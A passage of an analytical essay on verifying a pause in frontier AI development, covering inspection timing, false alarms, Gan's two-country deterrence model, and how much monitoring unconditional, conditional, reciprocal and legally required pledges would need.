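The response window is the time between the start of a breach and when it gives a decisive advantage. Rivals have to detect the breach and restart their own work within that time.

Suppose the window is four months and rivals need two months to restart, which leaves two months for detection. Inspectors who come every three months on a fixed schedule will be too late if the cheating starts the day after a visit. If they come at random, once every three months on average, they have a 49% chance of arriving within two months, whenever the cheating starts. That chance would deter the developer that stands to lose 30, but not the one that stands to lose 5.

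Judgments about capability can take longer still. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15 and came out 16 weeks later, on November 5. The review wasn't meant to give rapid warning, and confirming that a training run has stopped should be quicker. But a rival that waited for a capability judgment could lose its lead before getting one.

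### False alarms

Inspectors can also accuse an innocent developer. Suppose they check four developers every quarter, and each check has a 5% chance of reporting a breach that didn't happen. With 16 checks a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. If every developer has pledged to resume as soon as anyone breaks the pause, the agreement is more likely than not to collapse within a year even if everyone keeps it.

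An automatic reciprocal pledge leaves something to chance, because a false alarm could return all the developers to a dangerous race, and none of them fully controls whether that happens. The pledge resembles Schelling's black box with the roulette wheel, except that his box stopped once the other side complied. False alarms continue however well everyone behaves, so the risk of one gives developers very little reason to comply.

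False accusations weaken the reason to comply. With four checks a year, an honest developer has about a 19% chance of being falsely accused. If it would lose 30 from an accusation, it loses an average of 5.6 a year despite complying. To make cheating worse than complying, the yearly chance of catching a cheat has to rise from 25% to 39%.

The developers could wait for a second, independent check before anyone resumes. The chance of two false alarms in a row is only 0.25%, which lowers the yearly chance of an accidental collapse to about 4%. But if each check catches 80% of real breaches, both will catch only 64%, slightly too few to deter the developer that would lose 5. The second check also uses up part of the response window.

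### Gan's model of a pause between two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines detection, timing and cost in one model. In the model, two countries, one six months ahead, agree to stop making their AI more capable for up to 36 months while continuing safety research. Either can secretly resume capability work.

The model begins with what each outcome is worth to a country. In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 and control over the technology another 4, which the two countries expect to split equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither develops further, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff and developing subtracts 0.8. A joint pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. The same method gives 3.2 for an undetected breakout, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances.

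A country's threat to restart after discovering a breach will deter rivals only if the country would then want to restart. Here restarting gives it a payoff of 1.0 rather than 0.6, so the threat is credible.

In the deterrence calculation above, a country that cheats gains 0.7 if nobody notices and loses 1.5 if the other country restarts in time, so the chance of timely detection has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Inspections that produce a finding on average once every 31 months would be enough to reach 32% within that time. About two-thirds of breakouts would still succeed at this level, but the checking would deter cheating by making the expected loss larger than the expected gain.

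The countries must also be willing to pay for monitoring. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will spend more than that. In the example, spending 1.5 yields at most one finding every 18 months on average. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance of detection, so the agreement works only while a cheat needs at least that long to catch up.

The time a secret program needs to catch up shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips and a program that starts later has more computing power. It falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. It drops below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and from then on adequate monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

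Gan works out how far several changes would move that date.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| The country behind matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors check this | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |

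The agreement doesn't fail at 31.8 months, because by then a cheat would need more time to catch up than remains in the 36-month pause. The planned restart comes first, and the model no longer applies. Matched safety research helps by making the joint pause safer and therefore more valuable. The agreement weakens over time only because compute keeps growing, so also freezing the number of chips would stop the weakening.

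Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates don't predict how long a real agreement would last. The model also treats any overtaking as a decisive loss. Yet in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final capability level first after restarting as planned.

Under the much higher risks from the same simulation, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, against 2.3% for a full three-year pause. The leader would then rather stay paused than join the race, even after catching the other side cheating, and no amount of monitoring can deter a cheat who knows this. Schelling found the same difficulty in defending Hamburg with nuclear weapons. The threat to race becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the agreement then works from month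 6.1 to month 10.4.

### Companies instead of countries

Frontier developers resemble one another more than Gan's two countries do. The lagging country starts with far less research capacity and makes most of its early progress by picking up the leader's ideas, but it has fewer left to pick up as it gets closer. A rival with as much compute as the leader and the same six-month lag would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. That is less than the 6.9 months the agreement requires, so no pause could begin at the original monitoring cost. Halving that cost would lower the requirement to 3.4 months and make a short pause possible.

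Companies may be able to check one another for less money. Six evaluators cost almost nothing compared with Anthropic's revenue. The greater drawback is the risk that a competitor learns something useful, which Gan's monitoring cost doesn't include.

A company also bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. If a developer cared about control of the technology but placed no separate value on survival, the catch-up time required under Gan's formulas would rise from 6.9 months to 11.5. Even with the original gap between the two sides, the agreement would fail in less than two months.

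On the other hand, a government can punish a company that cheats, while the only punishment in Gan's model is that the race resumes. If a fine cut the payoff of a developer caught cheating by another 2, nearly three times what it hoped to gain, the required catch-up time would fall to 3.3 months. Even two developers with equal compute and a six-month gap could then sustain a pause for about six months.

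Gan also assumes two parties and no false findings. With five or six companies, more innocent parties could be falsely accused, and antitrust law may stop the companies from arranging the checks among themselves.

### How much checking each pledge needs

An unconditional pledge needs the least checking if its purpose is to warn others. An evaluator who had seen the evidence would have to confirm that the developer had reached its tripwire and stopped the work it had pledged to stop. The confirmation could come a few weeks late, because the developer stops regardless of what its rivals do. But a rival that stopped in response would want regular updates, since it could lose a great deal if the first developer quietly resumed.

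When a developer promises to pause only while it is well ahead, somebody also has to check how far behind its rivals are. Their own reports can't be trusted, because rivals gain if the leader thinks they are far behind and stops. At minimum, one evaluator would need access to the best unreleased models at the leader and its closest competitors, and would publish only whether the gap is larger than a stated number of months. METR's pilot with four companies early in 2026 suggests that developers might accept the same evaluator, although comparing their private models would be more delicate.

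A reciprocal pledge requires finding out quickly whether every developer it names is complying. For a pause of about three months, the minimum is probably an embedded team at each company, with access to compute records and a list of every place where the company owns or rents chips. Employees would need a protected way to contact the teams. If the teams reported every two weeks and took two more weeks to confirm a suspected breach, and rivals then had six weeks to restart, the response would take ten weeks and fit within a four-month window. Apart from the evaluators at Anthropic, little of this was in place in December 2026. A pause of a year or more would also need a way to track chips, because developers would have more time to move work out of the evaluators' sight.

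A legal requirement can work with less frequent checks if the penalties are large. If a company gains 10 by cheating and loses 90 if caught, a detection chance of just over 10% is enough to deter it. A regulator could set a compute cap, require companies to keep records and send inspectors without warning, and it wouldn't need the companies' consent to keep doing so. But its powers would end at the border, so a pause that included China would require each government to let foreign inspectors count the chips in its data centers, or at least to accept a device on the chips that did the counting.
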